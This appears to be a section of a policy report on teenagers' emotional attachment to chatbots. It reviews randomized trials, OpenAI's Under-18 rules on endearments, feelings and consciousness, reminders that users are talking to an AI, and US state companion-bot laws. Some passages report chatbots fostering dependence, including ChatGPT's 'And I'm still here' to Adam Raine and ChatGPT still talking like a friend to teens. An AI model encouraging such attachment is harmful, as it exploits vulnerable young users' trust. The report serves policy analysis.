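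The benefit is harder to find over several weeks. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) randomly assigned 183 adults to chat with Replika or play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day over three weeks. Among the 155 who finished, the two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, in the quality of their social lives, or in how they thought the activity had affected their relationships. Because the control group used no chatbot, the trial directly tests whether using one makes people lonelier. But with fewer than 80 people in each group, it would often have missed an effect smaller than about half a standard deviation, and a change in loneliness close to that size would still be substantial.

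The one difference was that the Replika group reported a stronger desire to connect with others after one week and after two, though this difference had disappeared by the end. The questions were about whether people wanted or needed someone to talk to, support, or company "right now", so a high score could mean that the chatbot had made people more sociable or that it had left them wanting something it couldn't supply.

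### The trial by MIT and OpenAI

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang et al., 2025), the best-known trial, analysed 981 people who had agreed to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of nine combinations of format (text, neutral voice or engaging voice) and topic (personal, non-personal or none set). They measured loneliness, time spent with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use of it.

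None of the assigned conditions had a significant effect on any of these outcomes. Participants who chose to use ChatGPT more did consistently worse, whichever condition they were in.

The first half of that result corrects earlier reports. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), a companion paper led by OpenAI staff, had said that voice users fared better than text users when the analysis controlled for time spent. That adjustment is risky because people decided how long to talk after they knew which version they had, so comparing only those who spent equal time partly undoes the random assignment.

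Phang and colleagues report that people who socialised less at the start later used ChatGPT slightly more (a correlation of -0.09), and that those who used it more then saw a larger fall in socialising (-0.22). The second correlation means that usage accounts for about 5% of the variation in how people's social lives changed. It does not prove, as people sometimes assume, that heavy use of ChatGPT causes loneliness, because the researchers did not assign heavy use.

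Fang and colleagues controlled for how lonely and sociable each person was at the start, which weakens the explanation that isolated people were already inclined to use ChatGPT more. But an event during the study, such as a breakup in the second week, could still lead someone both to withdraw from friends and to spend hours with ChatGPT.

The trial also can't show whether ChatGPT helps or harms people overall. Participants ended the month less lonely on average, but they also spent less time with others. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that the season could explain both changes, because no group went without a chatbot. Only 39% of the 2,539 people recruited met the requirements for completing the study, and that group may not have included people who became badly attached to ChatGPT or found it unbearable.

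### Whether a chatbot's manner causes attachment

OpenAI assumes that ChatGPT's endearments and claims to have feelings help to produce attachment. Kirk and colleagues tested a similar idea with Llama, an openly available language model. They used a steering vector, a technique for turning a trait up or down inside a model, to create versions that ranged from cold and formal to relationship-seeking. The most relationship-seeking version joked, expressed emotions, claimed to have lived through things, confided in users and showed interest in them. Each of the 2,028 British adults in the study talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

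People who used the relationship-seeking versions became more attached than those who used the cool ones. On scales from 0 to 100, they scored 6 points higher on sadness when conversations ended and 10 points higher on feeling understood. They placed the AI 14 points closer to "friend" on a scale from tool to friend, although on average people still saw it as more of a tool. They also became about 5 points more inclined to believe that AI really is conscious.

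This is good evidence for OpenAI's general approach, but it doesn't show which rules matter, because the study introduced the jokes, emotions and confidences together. Attachment peaked at moderate warmth, and the most effusive version put people off. Kirk and colleagues estimate that a typical model released in 2025 was fairly close to that peak. Removing only the most extravagant declarations of love might therefore do little to reduce ordinary attachment.

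Kirk and colleagues also tested whether the subject of conversation mattered, by randomly assigning some people to discuss emotional and personal matters and others to discuss British politics. Emotional conversations raised reliance, such as wanting to take problems to the AI and acting on its advice, by almost 9 points. A relationship-seeking manner in the AI raised it by less than 3. A teenager who brings every worry to ChatGPT may therefore come to rely on it even if its manner is businesslike.

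Despite the extra attachment, average emotional health after a month was the same for people with the warm and cool versions, and the estimate was precise enough to rule out a difference larger than about a twentieth of a standard deviation. Social health did not differ significantly either. People who discussed emotional matters ended with very slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics. But they were no worse off than a separate group who had talked to the AI only once, so the researchers suspect they missed out on a benefit rather than being directly harmed.

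The researchers did find one pattern that resembles dependence. In 23% of participants, sadness at parting from the AI rose over the month while enjoyment of it fell. Relationship-seeking versions produced about one extra case for every 23 people who used them. This pattern is far from a diagnosis, since the classification sorted everyone into one of four patterns and a slight rise and a slight fall may have been enough. A person can also be fond of something, enjoy it less than at first, and come to no harm.

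### What averages can hide

A chatbot can seriously harm a small share of its users even if its average effect is near zero. Suppose one user in 100 became lonelier by a full standard deviation, a large change, and nobody else changed. The average would move by a hundredth of a standard deviation, too little for even the British trial to detect. On a product with 100 million users under 18, one in 100 would be a million young people.

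Emotional use of ChatGPT is concentrated among a small share of users. Besides the trial, Phang and colleagues ran automated classifiers over more than 3 million real conversations, looking for signs such as affection, loneliness and requests for support. They looked closely at about 6,000 of the heaviest users of ChatGPT's voice mode. Even in this group, most people almost never showed any given sign. The signs appeared regularly in the top tenth, and a few users showed them in more than half of their conversations. OpenAI's later estimate that 0.15% of weekly users show heightened attachment is consistent with this pattern.

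In a survey of 4,076 people that accompanied the analysis, heavy users were only slightly more likely than others to call ChatGPT a friend, and few people in either group did. Those who did tended to have more emotional conversations with it, and ChatGPT used pet names and talked about the relationship more often with them. The data can't show whether ChatGPT encouraged these users or followed their lead.

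Over three months, most heavy users' habits stayed about the same or became less emotional, while a small number of users' habits became more emotional. This is evidence against the idea that ordinary use steadily makes people more attached. But Phang and colleagues knew little about these people's lives and couldn't tell whether ChatGPT's behaviour or something else had caused the changes.

### The case for benefit

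A teenager who stops confiding in a chatbot won't necessarily start confiding in a person. About 7% of Gallup's respondents had no strong in-person friendship. Gallup also found that young people with no trusted adult outside the family were more likely to lack every kind of friendship it asked about. They may have no one but ChatGPT to talk to late at night.

Some teenagers also say that companions give them practice. *Teens, AI, and the Illusion of Intimacy*, a summary of the Common Sense survey, reports that 39% of users had applied skills from these conversations in real life, most often starting conversations, then giving advice and expressing emotions. The other 60% didn't use companions for practice. Nobody checked whether the practice worked, but a shy 14-year-old could plausibly benefit from rehearsing an apology. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a research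 review, finds that users consistently value chatbots for low-stakes venting, rehearsing conversations and coping with stress.

Few teenagers seem to confuse AI companions with friends. Two thirds of those who had used AI companions found the conversations less satisfying than talking to real friends, and 10% found them more satisfying. Yet a third had chosen to discuss something important with an AI companion instead of a person. These conversations may have replaced ones with people, but some may have been about things the teenager would otherwise have told no one.

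Isolated people may gain the most. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* cites a large study of Japanese adults in which use of AI companions was associated with greater wellbeing, most strongly among lonely people. In *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults*, a survey in Guangzhou, China, people who used AI for company were less lonely than those who didn't, especially if they had few human connections. But among the users, those who were more dependent on it were lonelier.

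These encouraging correlations call for the same caution as Gallup's discouraging one. A 75-year-old who has learned to use a chatbot may be healthier, or get more help from grandchildren, than one who hasn't. The Guangzhou result does support distinguishing between having some company from a chatbot and being unable to do without it.

A company may be able to keep much of the benefit while making its chatbot less like a friend. In the British trial, people rated the cool versions just as helpful as the warm ones. They also grew to like the cool versions, and the warm versions' lead in engagement ratings shrank from 11 points in the first session to 4 by the twentieth. OpenAI worries that teenagers who find ChatGPT too cold will move to a less safe product. The shrinking gap offers some reassurance, although bored teenagers, unlike the trial's participants, haven't agreed to keep talking.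 The cool versions also left people feeling less understood, and feeling understood may be what a lonely teenager wants from a chatbot.

### How far results from adults apply to teenagers

The people in Guingrich and Graziano's trial were 18 to 72 years old, with an average age of 34. In the MIT and OpenAI trial, the largest age group was 31 to 40. Applying these trials' results to a 13-year-old takes some guesswork, more for some results than for others.

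The effect of a chatbot's manner on attachment probably carries over to teenagers. It appeared in a sample chosen to resemble the British adult population, so it doesn't depend on an unusual group of people, and there is no obvious reason why teenagers would respond the opposite way. The size of the effect could be quite different, however. It may be larger in teenagers if they question a chatbot's intentions less than adults do, as the American Psychological Association says.

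The lack of any effect on wellbeing is weaker evidence about teenagers. Most adults already have friends, partners or colleagues, and using a chatbot for ten minutes a day for a month is unlikely to change that. Teenagers are still learning how to make friends and repair a friendship after a quarrel. If a chatbot replaced some of that practice, any harm might take years to appear, and a loneliness questionnaire after four weeks would not detect it.

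The amount of use also differs. Trial participants were asked to use a chatbot for five or ten minutes a day, while the Raine family's lawyers count more than 300 chats a day in the last month of Adam's life. Evidence that small amounts of use are harmless to adults is of very little help in judging a case like his.

Younger people are also not always more vulnerable. In the MIT and OpenAI trial, older participants were more likely to be emotionally dependent on ChatGPT at the end of the month. Kirk and colleagues found that younger adults were more likely to have sought companionship from AI. These results are compatible, since the people most likely to seek companionship from AI need not be those it affects most. But we can infer little about people under 18 from either trend.

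Researchers could study teenagers directly without assigning lonely 14-year-olds to an affectionate chatbot. They could recruit teenagers who already use one for company and ask a randomly chosen half to stop for a month, with support available. This would test how chatbot use affects people who choose it, which the adult trials did not do. The study would need to run until the distress of stopping had passed, because that distress could make the chatbot look helpful.

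OpenAI could also use its own records to compare users just before and just after they turn 18, when they leave ChatGPT for Teens. The two groups are otherwise much alike, so if signs of attachment rose soon after the protections ended, the protections had probably been reducing them. The results might not apply to 13-year-olds, and they could be harder to interpret because many people leave school or home at about the same age.

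## Setting the rules for how ChatGPT talks about itself and the relationship

The British trial by Kirk and colleagues could not show which humanlike behaviours OpenAI should forbid, but OpenAI still chose particular ones to forbid in its Under-18 Principles. The wording matters because OpenAI trains its models to follow these rules and outsiders test ChatGPT against them. An ordinary sentence like "I'm glad you told me" can pass or fail depending on which version of a rule someone applies.

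### From roleplay to everyday conversation

OpenAI began with roleplay. Its *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (October 2025) came two months before the principles and describes an under-18 version of ChatGPT with less "sexual, romantic or violent roleplay".

The first Under-18 Principles, in December 2025, were stricter. According to ContentGrip's *OpenAI just added rules for how ChatGPT talks to teens*, they ruled out first-person romantic or sexual roleplay even when the prompt was fictional, historical or educational. OpenAI listed romantic roleplay among the subjects requiring extra care, along with self-harm, disordered eating and requests to keep secrets about unsafe behaviour. The inclusion of secrets is also relevant to attachment, since keeping them is a large part of being a confidant. The December announcement did not mention what the model may say about its own feelings.

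In August 2026, OpenAI extended the principles from roleplay to ordinary conversation, where they are much harder to enforce. A classifier can recognise a romantic scene fairly easily, but it is more likely to miss an implied feeling, which may take up only four words at the end of a useful answer.

### What each rule permits and forbids

The ban on romantic language includes terms of endearment, so ChatGPT should not call a teenager "sweetheart" or declare its love. A teenager can presumably still ask how to tell whether a classmate likes her, or what Romeo means when he compares Juliet to the sun, because the romance doesn't involve ChatGPT. OpenAI's one-line summary, that ChatGPT "should not use romantic language", doesn't make this distinction, and read literally, it would rule out helping with a valentine. But OpenAI also says it wants teenagers to be able to learn and create, which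 favours the looser reading.

The rule on sexual and violent roleplay is more exact. According to the August text quoted by the Youth AI Safety Institute, the model "should not enable first-person sexual or violent roleplay", even if it is not graphic or explicit. First-person roleplay means speaking as a character rather than describing one. A teenager can ask ChatGPT for a story about a siege, but can't have it play a soldier who is attacking him. "Enable" is broader than "take part in", and seems to cover scenes in which only the teenager plays a role.

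As ContentGrip summarises it, the December rule against first-person romantic roleplay applies even when the purpose is educational. This prevents some legitimate schoolwork. For example, ChatGPT couldn't read Romeo while a drama student practises Juliet, though it could explain the scene or check that she knows her lines. OpenAI had a good reason to allow no exception for schoolwork, because "it's for school" would be an obvious excuse for getting around the rule.

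The principles' rule on feelings is narrower than OpenAI's descriptions of it. According to the text the institute quotes, the model should not suggest "that it has personal feelings for a U18 user" (a user under 18). In its announcement, OpenAI says ChatGPT should not imply that it has feelings at all. If ChatGPT told a 14-year-old, "I love this song," it would break the rule as announced but arguably not the rule as written, because the feeling is about a song rather than the user.

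The two statements on consciousness differ in a similar way. The text forbids the model to "claim consciousness or sentience", while the announcement forbids it even to imply consciousness. "I kept thinking about what you said yesterday" doesn't claim consciousness, but it implies a mind that stays active between conversations. The announcement's wording is the better guide for anyone trying to prevent attachment. Expressing affection for the user probably encourages attachment more than implying an inner life does, but a chatbot that describes favourite songs and passing moods also sounds more like someone who could be fond of the user.

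Neither version stops a teenager from discussing machine consciousness. ChatGPT can explain why philosophers disagree about it, as long as it doesn't offer itself as an example of a conscious machine.

The model also should not "imply embodiment through physical behaviors or presence". That excludes a typed hug, a remark about having just got home, and "I'm sitting right here with you". The phrase "I'm here" is harder to classify. A customer-service bot uses it to mean "I'm available", but in the exchange the Raine family's lawyers quote, ChatGPT offered Adam company with "And I'm still here". A sensible tester would judge the meaning from the conversation. Voice conversations raise the same problem, since a laugh or an audible breath is also a physical behaviour.

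The ban on encouraging emotional dependence is the hardest rule to apply to a single reply. A reply plainly breaks it by saying "you don't need them, you have me" or by expressing hurt when the teenager says goodnight. But a teenager can also become dependent through sixty kind and sensible replies, none of which encourages dependence. To catch this, the model would have to detect a pattern, such as a third night spent on the same quarrel, and ask the teenager whether anyone else knows about the quarrel. Detecting that pattern requires memory, which the Raines' lawyers list among the features that fostered Adam's attachment.

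Alongside the prohibitions, OpenAI committed in December to "encouraging offline relationships and trusted resources" when a teenager's conversation moves into riskier territory. An ordinary bad day at school doesn't qualify, so how often ChatGPT should bring up other people in everyday conversation is a matter of judgement. OpenAI also committed that ChatGPT should neither condescend to teenagers nor treat them as adults, which limits how often it can do this. If every answer ended with advice to talk to a trusted adult, teenagers would soon stop reading that advice. Asking about someone the teenager has already mentioned ("Does your sister know?") also encourages them to turn to other people, without sounding like stock advice.

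### How the teen rules differ from the adult ones

The Model Spec's general principles apply to both teenagers and adults. The main difference is how much of ChatGPT's behavior a user can change. OpenAI puts as many instructions as it can at the lowest level of authority, where context alone can override them. For example, a user who asks ChatGPT to talk like a realistic pirate implicitly lifts the default against swearing. An adult can similarly shift the tone by flirting or setting up an affectionate character, but a teenager's flirting should not affect the age-based rules.

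Some protections against emotional attachment apply to users of all ages. Under OpenAI's October 2025 revision of its Model Spec, models should support and respect users' real-world relationships. OpenAI's work on emotional reliance also covered all users. Under the general rules of 2025, the model was supposed to treat whether it is conscious as an open question rather than answer yes or no.

The table compares those general rules with the two versions for teenagers. The December column is based on OpenAI's announcement and ContentGrip's summary. The August column is based on OpenAI's announcement, passages the Youth AI Safety Institute quoted, and Axios's report on endearments.

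| Subject | Adults (general rules, 2025) | Teenagers, December 2025 | Teenagers, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romance | Romantic roleplay allowed on request | No first-person romantic roleplay, whatever the stated purpose | No romantic language or endearments in any conversation |
| Emotional dependence | Avoid unhealthy reliance | General rule, plus a commitment to real-world support | Explicit rule against encouraging it |
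| Feelings | Polite expressions such as "I'm glad" accepted | Not mentioned in the announcement | No suggestion of personal feelings for the user |
| Consciousness | An open question | Not mentioned in the announcement | No claim to consciousness or sentience |
| Body or presence | Can play a character with a body | Not mentioned in the announcement | No implied body or physical presence |
| First-person sexual or violent roleplay | Fewer limits than for teenagers | No sexual roleplay, whatever the stated purpose | None, even if mild |
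| People offline | Support and respect real-world relationships | Encourage offline relationships and trusted resources | Same commitment |

Elgan (2026), in *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you*, reads this difference as an admission that OpenAI knows its chatbot's humanlike behaviour does harm, can switch it off at will, and leaves it on for adults because it is profitable. "At will" goes too far, since publishing a rule against a behaviour doesn't by itself stop a model from doing it. But Elgan has a point about adults, because a 19-year-old can also mistake a chatbot's politeness for affection.

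OpenAI would presumably answer that adults should have autonomy, since the Spec aims to give users as much freedom as is safe. That is a decent argument for letting adults have a flirtatious chatbot if they ask for one, but a much weaker argument for letting ChatGPT imply by default that it has feelings when they haven't asked. OpenAI could extend the teen rule against implying feelings to everyone as a default without taking any choice away.

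### One message under three sets of rules

In an invented example, someone who has talked to ChatGPT most evenings for a month writes, "you're my best friend, do you like me back?" The replies that follow are also invented.

ChatGPT could answer an adult: "That's kind of you. I like talking with you too, and I hope you've got good people around you as well." OpenAI's sample answer from October 2025 is similar. If the adult has asked ChatGPT to play a romantic character, it could reply in that role. It should not tell the adult that other friends are unnecessary.

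A 15-year-old's message needs more care, because "like me back" may be a romantic question. Under the December principles, ChatGPT had to rule out romance and point the teenager towards people offline. It might have replied, "I can't be a boyfriend or girlfriend, but I really like our chats. Who do you spend time with at school?" Nothing in OpenAI's December announcement prohibits ChatGPT from saying "I really like our chats."

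The August rules exclude a reply that says "I really like our chats" because the phrase suggests a personal feeling about the teenager. An acceptable answer now has to disappoint the teenager: "I'm an AI, so I don't have feelings and I can't like you back. It makes sense that this feels close, though, because you've talked about a lot here. Is there anyone you'd want to tell some of it to?" The second sentence offers comfort by taking the teenager's feeling seriously and explaining where it came from, without claiming to feel the same.

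If a teenager asks ChatGPT whether it has feelings and it avoids the question with something like "You're great to talk to!", the teenager will reasonably hear a yes, even though the reply doesn't explicitly claim feelings. OpenAI's December commitments include being transparent and setting clear expectations, so ChatGPT should answer the question directly.

A reply can also fail by being too cold. "I am a language model and cannot form relationships. Please speak to a trusted adult" breaks none of the prohibitions, but it is humiliating to read after risking a question like that.

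### When the teenager raises the subject first

At the launch, Lauren Jonas of OpenAI told reporters that "the model shouldn't call itself a friend", according to The Next Web. She made no exceptions. Under the written principles, the model should reportedly take extra care not to "initiate relational framing". If that wording is in force, it is narrower than her statement, because it falls short of a prohibition and applies only when the model brings up the relationship first.

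Because the teenager brought it up in the invented message, a model that replied "Of course we're friends!" would contradict Jonas but would not have initiated anything. The other August rules close part of this gap. They still forbid "I like you too", whoever spoke first, because it suggests personal feelings for the user. But ChatGPT could still accept being called a best friend, answer to a pet name the teenager has given it, or talk about "our" evenings together.

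Memory makes it even harder to tell who initiated what. If a teenager calls ChatGPT "bestie" on Monday and it opens Tuesday's conversation with "Hey bestie", it may have started the exchange or may only be using the nickname the teenager chose. The Model Spec offers some help when the model itself slipped earlier. The model's previous messages have no authority and should not influence how it interprets higher-ranking rules, so mistakenly calling itself a friend at message 40 doesn't justify doing so again at message 41.

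A rule that only stops ChatGPT from starting talk about a relationship mainly protects teenagers who have shown no interest in one. Teenagers who raise the subject themselves are more likely to be attached already, so it matters how ChatGPT responds to them. The Youth AI Safety Institute reported in October that ChatGPT "still talks like a friend when teens treat it like a person", as one would expect from a model that avoids starting such talk but goes along with it when a teenager does.

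OpenAI might still have had a reason for the softer wording. Teenagers say "thanks bestie" to all sorts of people and things, and a chatbot that responded each time with a statement about its nature would be tiresome and a little insulting. A better rule could let teenagers use affectionate words without comment but bar ChatGPT from returning them with replies such as "Of course we're friends!" It could also require ChatGPT to answer plainly when a teenager asks what it feels or whether the two of them are friends.

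### What the October 2026 revision changed

Ten weeks after the launch, OpenAI rewrote the whole Model Spec and organised it around underlying values (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, October 29, 2026). Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that OpenAI treats faithfulness to what people actually want as the foundation. The other four values are avoiding harm, being honest, supporting people's own agency and acting with care. OpenAI also removed most of its style rules and began calling the model "GPT" instead of "the assistant".

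It is unconfirmed whether the October edition kept the teen section or changed its wording. Constantin's news story doesn't mention the Under-18 Principles, but that is weak evidence that OpenAI left them unchanged. Anyone who builds or tests against the August wording should first compare it with the October edition.

OpenAI probably kept the substance of these rules when it revised the Model Spec. It had just launched a product based on them, and eight states had sued it two weeks before the revision, partly over the models' imitation of human emotion. It had also grouped the Under-18 Principles with its hard safety rules rather than its style advice. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new documents in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the chain of command essentially unchanged and the philosophy and practice similar.

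However, Mowshowitz points out that the deleted "style guidance" included whole sections telling the model to love humanity and be curious, which he argues were never just matters of style. An editor removing style rules could just as easily mistake rules about endearments and expressed feelings for style, since they also concern how the model talks.

The general rules around the teen section are different now, even if OpenAI kept every sentence of the section itself. Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, reports from the changelog that style should now depend more on users' preferences. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a new part of the Spec covers how conversations and memories should inform the model's understanding of what people want. A teenager who has been affectionate for months has shown a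 clear preference. The age-based rules should override it, but the general rules now give the model more reason to pick up on it.

Constantin reports that the model should now avoid telling people what they want to hear, which is a second reason not to answer "do you like me back?" with a yes. The new emphasis on human agency also fits with helping a teenager think about whom to confide in while leaving the decision to them.

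Mowshowitz mainly complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach the model little about difficult cases. Teen rules need difficult examples too. Engineers and testers would learn more from seeing how OpenAI wants ChatGPT to answer a lonely 14-year-old who has just called it a friend than from seeing it refuse to play someone's girlfriend, because the refusal is much easier to write.

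### Warmth as a setting

Teenagers can choose how friendly ChatGPT sounds. On the day of the launch, the Youth AI Safety Institute published a screenshot from a teen account that offered "friendly" as a base style and let the user turn up the chatbot's warmth and enthusiasm. The account was linked to a parent's and had parental controls on, so linking alone does not remove these options. Robbie Torney and Jenny Radesky, writing for the institute, suggested that these settings may conflict with the rules on feelings. They argued that a warm voice can affect a teenager emotionally whatever the model says about itself.

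OpenAI says that personalisation options this simple don't make the tool seem like a human relationship. The chain of command partly supports this, because under the October 2025 Spec personalisation cannot override anything above the lowest level of authority. Even if a teenager sets warmth to its maximum, ChatGPT should not tell him that it cares about him.

The rules and the tone setting are compatible in principle because the rules mostly govern what ChatGPT claims, while the setting governs how it sounds. ChatGPT can praise a teenager's work warmly without implying much about its own inner life, as in "Yes! That was the hard step, and you got it." "I'm so proud of you" is about as warm but implies a good deal more. A model that has learned the difference can follow both the rules and the setting.

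That does not fully answer Torney and Radesky's worry that warmth alone may be enough to create attachment. In the British trial, attachment peaked at moderate warmth, which gives their worry some support, but the trial did not test a friendly tone separately from the expressed emotions that the teen rules forbid.

A teenager looking for company has more reason to turn up ChatGPT's warmth setting than one who wants help with homework, so the teenagers who choose the warmest version may mainly be those most likely to become attached. OpenAI would reply that a teenager who finds ChatGPT too cold may leave for a product with no such rules. It could keep the setting but lower its maximum for teenagers, or limit the extra warmth to schoolwork and creative projects. To choose between these options, it would need to compare signs of emotional reliance at different warmth levels, while accounting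 for the possibility that lonelier teenagers choose the higher ones.

### Supportive phrases that imply feelings

When a teenager admits to something painful, a kind listener often says "I'm glad you told me". If ChatGPT says this, it implies that it feels glad, and OpenAI's announcement forbids implied feelings. The version of the principles that the institute quotes might allow it, because being glad that someone spoke up is not quite a feeling for that person. Two competent testers using different versions of the rule could therefore disagree about whether the same reply failed.

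A teenager can easily take "I'm glad you told me" literally when it comes at midnight, straight after a confession, from a chatbot that has remembered a month of conversations. One defence of the phrase is that it is only a convention, just as people write "I'm afraid the library is closed" without being afraid. On this view, removing every such expression from ChatGPT would make it stilted and protect no one. That defence is more convincing for phrases like "I'm afraid the file is too large".

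A stronger defence is that the phrase reassures a frightened teenager that speaking up was right. A teenager who feels rebuffed may not tell the next person either, so any rule that made ChatGPT sound indifferent at that moment could do more harm than implying that it has feelings.

However, the model can usually offer the same support without saying "I" or describing feelings of its own. "Telling someone was a good step" praises the act, "That sounds really painful" keeps the focus on the teenager, and "It makes sense that you're scared" reassures. But a long run of these phrases begins to sound like a counselling handbook, and "that was a good step" can sound like grading. A writer drafting examples for the model would need to vary them and keep them short.

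Changing the wording won't solve everything, because much of ordinary English implies a mind, including "I understand", "I think" and "I'm sorry that happened". Banning all such phrases would leave ChatGPT barely able to hold a conversation. OpenAI could reasonably permit verbs of thinking, which describe what the software appears to do, and avoid verbs of liking, missing and caring. "Sorry" and "glad" fall in between. An occasional "I'm sorry that happened" in reply to bad news seems harmless, but the same words are a mistake when the teenager has just asked whether ChatGPT feels anything, because they imply that it does.

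## Reminding teenagers that ChatGPT is an AI

A model that follows the Under-18 Principles will still sometimes tell a teenager that it is sorry or that it understands, so OpenAI also uses reminders that ChatGPT is an AI. OpenAI has described these reminders only loosely, while several American states have begun to specify what such reminders must contain and how often they must appear.

### What a teenager sees

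OpenAI promised that the teen version would consistently identify ChatGPT as AI, but its announcement does not describe how. A permanent label beside the text box or a notice at the top of each new chat would fit the promise. eWeek's *OpenAI Just Changed How ChatGPT Works for Teens* mentions "occasional prompts" telling young users that they are talking to AI, which suggests that the reminders are not always visible. Axios counted the AI reminders among the break reminders. If they appear only with break reminders, a teenager who uses ChatGPT for ten minutes a day might never see one.

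For teenagers who already know that ChatGPT is an AI, the most useful part of the break reminder may be its message that nobody has to answer straight away. This is because a teenager who thinks of ChatGPT as a friend may feel rude closing the app, just as people can feel rude leaving a friend's message unanswered.

Teenagers who get the introductory screens see them only once, probably before any attachment has formed.

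A teenager can get a reminder on demand only by asking ChatGPT. Brent Thomas, OpenAI's policy head for Australia and New Zealand, said that ChatGPT "should not present itself as human or sentient", so if a teenager asks whether a person is typing, it should plainly say no.

Thomas's remark comes from 1News' *I'm not human*, a New Zealand news report that claims more than OpenAI does. It opens by saying that teenagers will be warned that chatbots are not human, cannot feel emotions and cannot fall in love. The report attributes warnings that AI is not human to Thomas, but his quoted words on feelings and romance are about what ChatGPT should avoid saying. The journalist seems to have turned those rules into messages for teenagers. A chatbot can avoid declaring love without saying that it cannot love, and OpenAI does not appear to have promised that ChatGPT will tell teenagers this.

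A notice that AI "cannot feel" would also be hard to reconcile with OpenAI's general rules from 2025, which required the model to treat its own consciousness as an open question. "You're talking to an AI" avoids that problem because it makes no claim about feelings.

### How the break reminder developed

OpenAI introduced break reminders for all users on August 4, 2025, to discourage overuse. MacRumors' *OpenAI Adds Break Reminders and Mental Health Features to ChatGPT* (2025) quotes the company's explanation: "Our goal isn't to hold your attention, but to help you use it well." 9to5Mac (2025) called the reminder a subtle nudge and expected it to change over time. In the same announcement, OpenAI said it was working on detecting emotional dependency and planned to stop giving yes-or-no answers to questions such as whether to leave a partner.

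In December 2025, when OpenAI published the first Under-18 Principles, it listed the reminders among its supports for healthy use. In July 2026 it announced more frequent reminders for teenagers and described them as encouragement to "pause and step away", without mentioning AI. It added the message about talking to an AI with the August launch. The same pop-up now has to limit time and correct a possible misunderstanding about what ChatGPT is. The best moment for one may be wrong for the other, since a teenager can form a mistaken idea of ChatGPT in the first five minutes.

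OpenAI has said only that reminders appear after "extended time" in ChatGPT. It has not announced an interval for teenagers or adults, so "more frequent" could mean every 40 minutes instead of every hour, or every two hours instead of every three. It also hasn't said whether a new chat restarts the clock, whether time on a phone and a laptop adds up, or whether reading counts as use. A parent who never sees a reminder therefore cannot tell whether the feature has failed or the teenager hasn't used ChatGPT long enough to trigger it. Testers can only estimate the rule by using the product for hours.

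OpenAI could publish the current interval between reminders and still adjust it as it learns. Teenagers who knew the interval might try to avoid the reminders, but if they can do that by opening a new chat, OpenAI should count time across chats.

### What state laws require

Twelve states had passed laws on companion chatbots by September 2026, and all twelve require providers to tell users that they are talking to an AI, according to *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). The laws of New York, California and Hawaii were already in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027.

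The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), which took effect on January 1, 2026, requires a company to tell users of any age that a companion chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would otherwise take it for a human. If the company knows that a user is a minor, it must disclose that the chatbot is AI regardless. It must also remind the minor, at least every three hours of "continuing" interaction, to take a break and that the chatbot is "artificially generated and not human". People injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. OpenAI's teen reminder combines the same two messages, although its July and August announcements don't mention the law.

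New York's first companion law protects both adults and minors. New York State Senate's *§ 1702. Notifications* (2025) requires a notice at the beginning of an interaction, though no more than once a day, and again at least every three hours if the interaction continues. The notice, spoken or written, must state that the user is not communicating with a human, but it need not suggest a break.

In March 2026, Washington and Oregon passed laws that take effect on January 1, 2027. Gluck (2026) compares them with California's in *Comparison of Chatbot Laws*. Washington has the shortest interval, requiring a notice for minors at the beginning and then at least every hour. Everyone else gets one at the beginning and every three hours. Oregon copies California's three-hour reminder, including the suggestion to take a break, but applies it when a company "has reason to believe" that a user is a minor.

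That difference affects teenagers whom OpenAI identifies by age prediction. OpenAI knows that a user is a minor if they enter their age as 15. But if a user claims to be an adult and OpenAI's software estimates that they are under 18, OpenAI could argue in California that it suspects the user is a minor but does not know it. That argument would probably fail in Oregon.

California has since replaced its reminder requirement for minors with SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 10, 2026. The law's text, available in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), deletes SB 243's duties towards known minors and adds much longer ones. A company that lets children use a companion chatbot must notify them that the chatbot is an AI and reinforce the notice "periodically during extended interactions", in language and a format suited to a child. The law removes the three-hour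 interval and does not set another.

Adam's Law also sets default limits of one hour for a continuous session and two hours a day across all the company's companion chatbots. Only a parent who has linked an account can change these defaults. If the law covers ChatGPT, the chatbot must also not claim to be sentient, conscious, human or capable of emotion.

California would apparently have no rule on repeating the notice to minors for the first six months of 2027. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) states that the law takes effect on January 1, 2027, while most of its new duties start on July 1. The deletion of the old reminder requirement has no delayed date. The general duty to correct a misleading impression that a chatbot is human would remain. The gap may matter little in practice, since a company is unlikely to remove a working reminder for half a year, just as Washington begins to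 require an hourly one.

New York passed a second law, New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), which also takes effect on January 1, 2027. It bars chatbots from telling minors anything that suggests the chatbot is human, is alive, has human emotions or has a personal relationship with the user. It adds no reminder, but the notices required by the older law stay in force. In ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026), Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, who wrote the three-state comparison, warned that several of the banned categories are broadly worded or undefined.

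| Law | Starts | First notice to minors | Repeat notice to minors | Must suggest a break | Covers ChatGPT? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | January 2026; minors' reminder apparently ends December 2026 | Yes, no set moment | Every three hours | Yes | Probably |
| New York, first law | In force | Start of interaction, once a day at most | Every three hours | No | Doubtful |
| Washington, HB 2225 | January 2027 | Start of interaction | Every hour | No | Probably |
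| Oregon, SB 1546 | January 2027 | Yes, no set moment | Every three hours | Yes | Doubtful |
| New York, second law | January 2027 | None | None | No | Yes |
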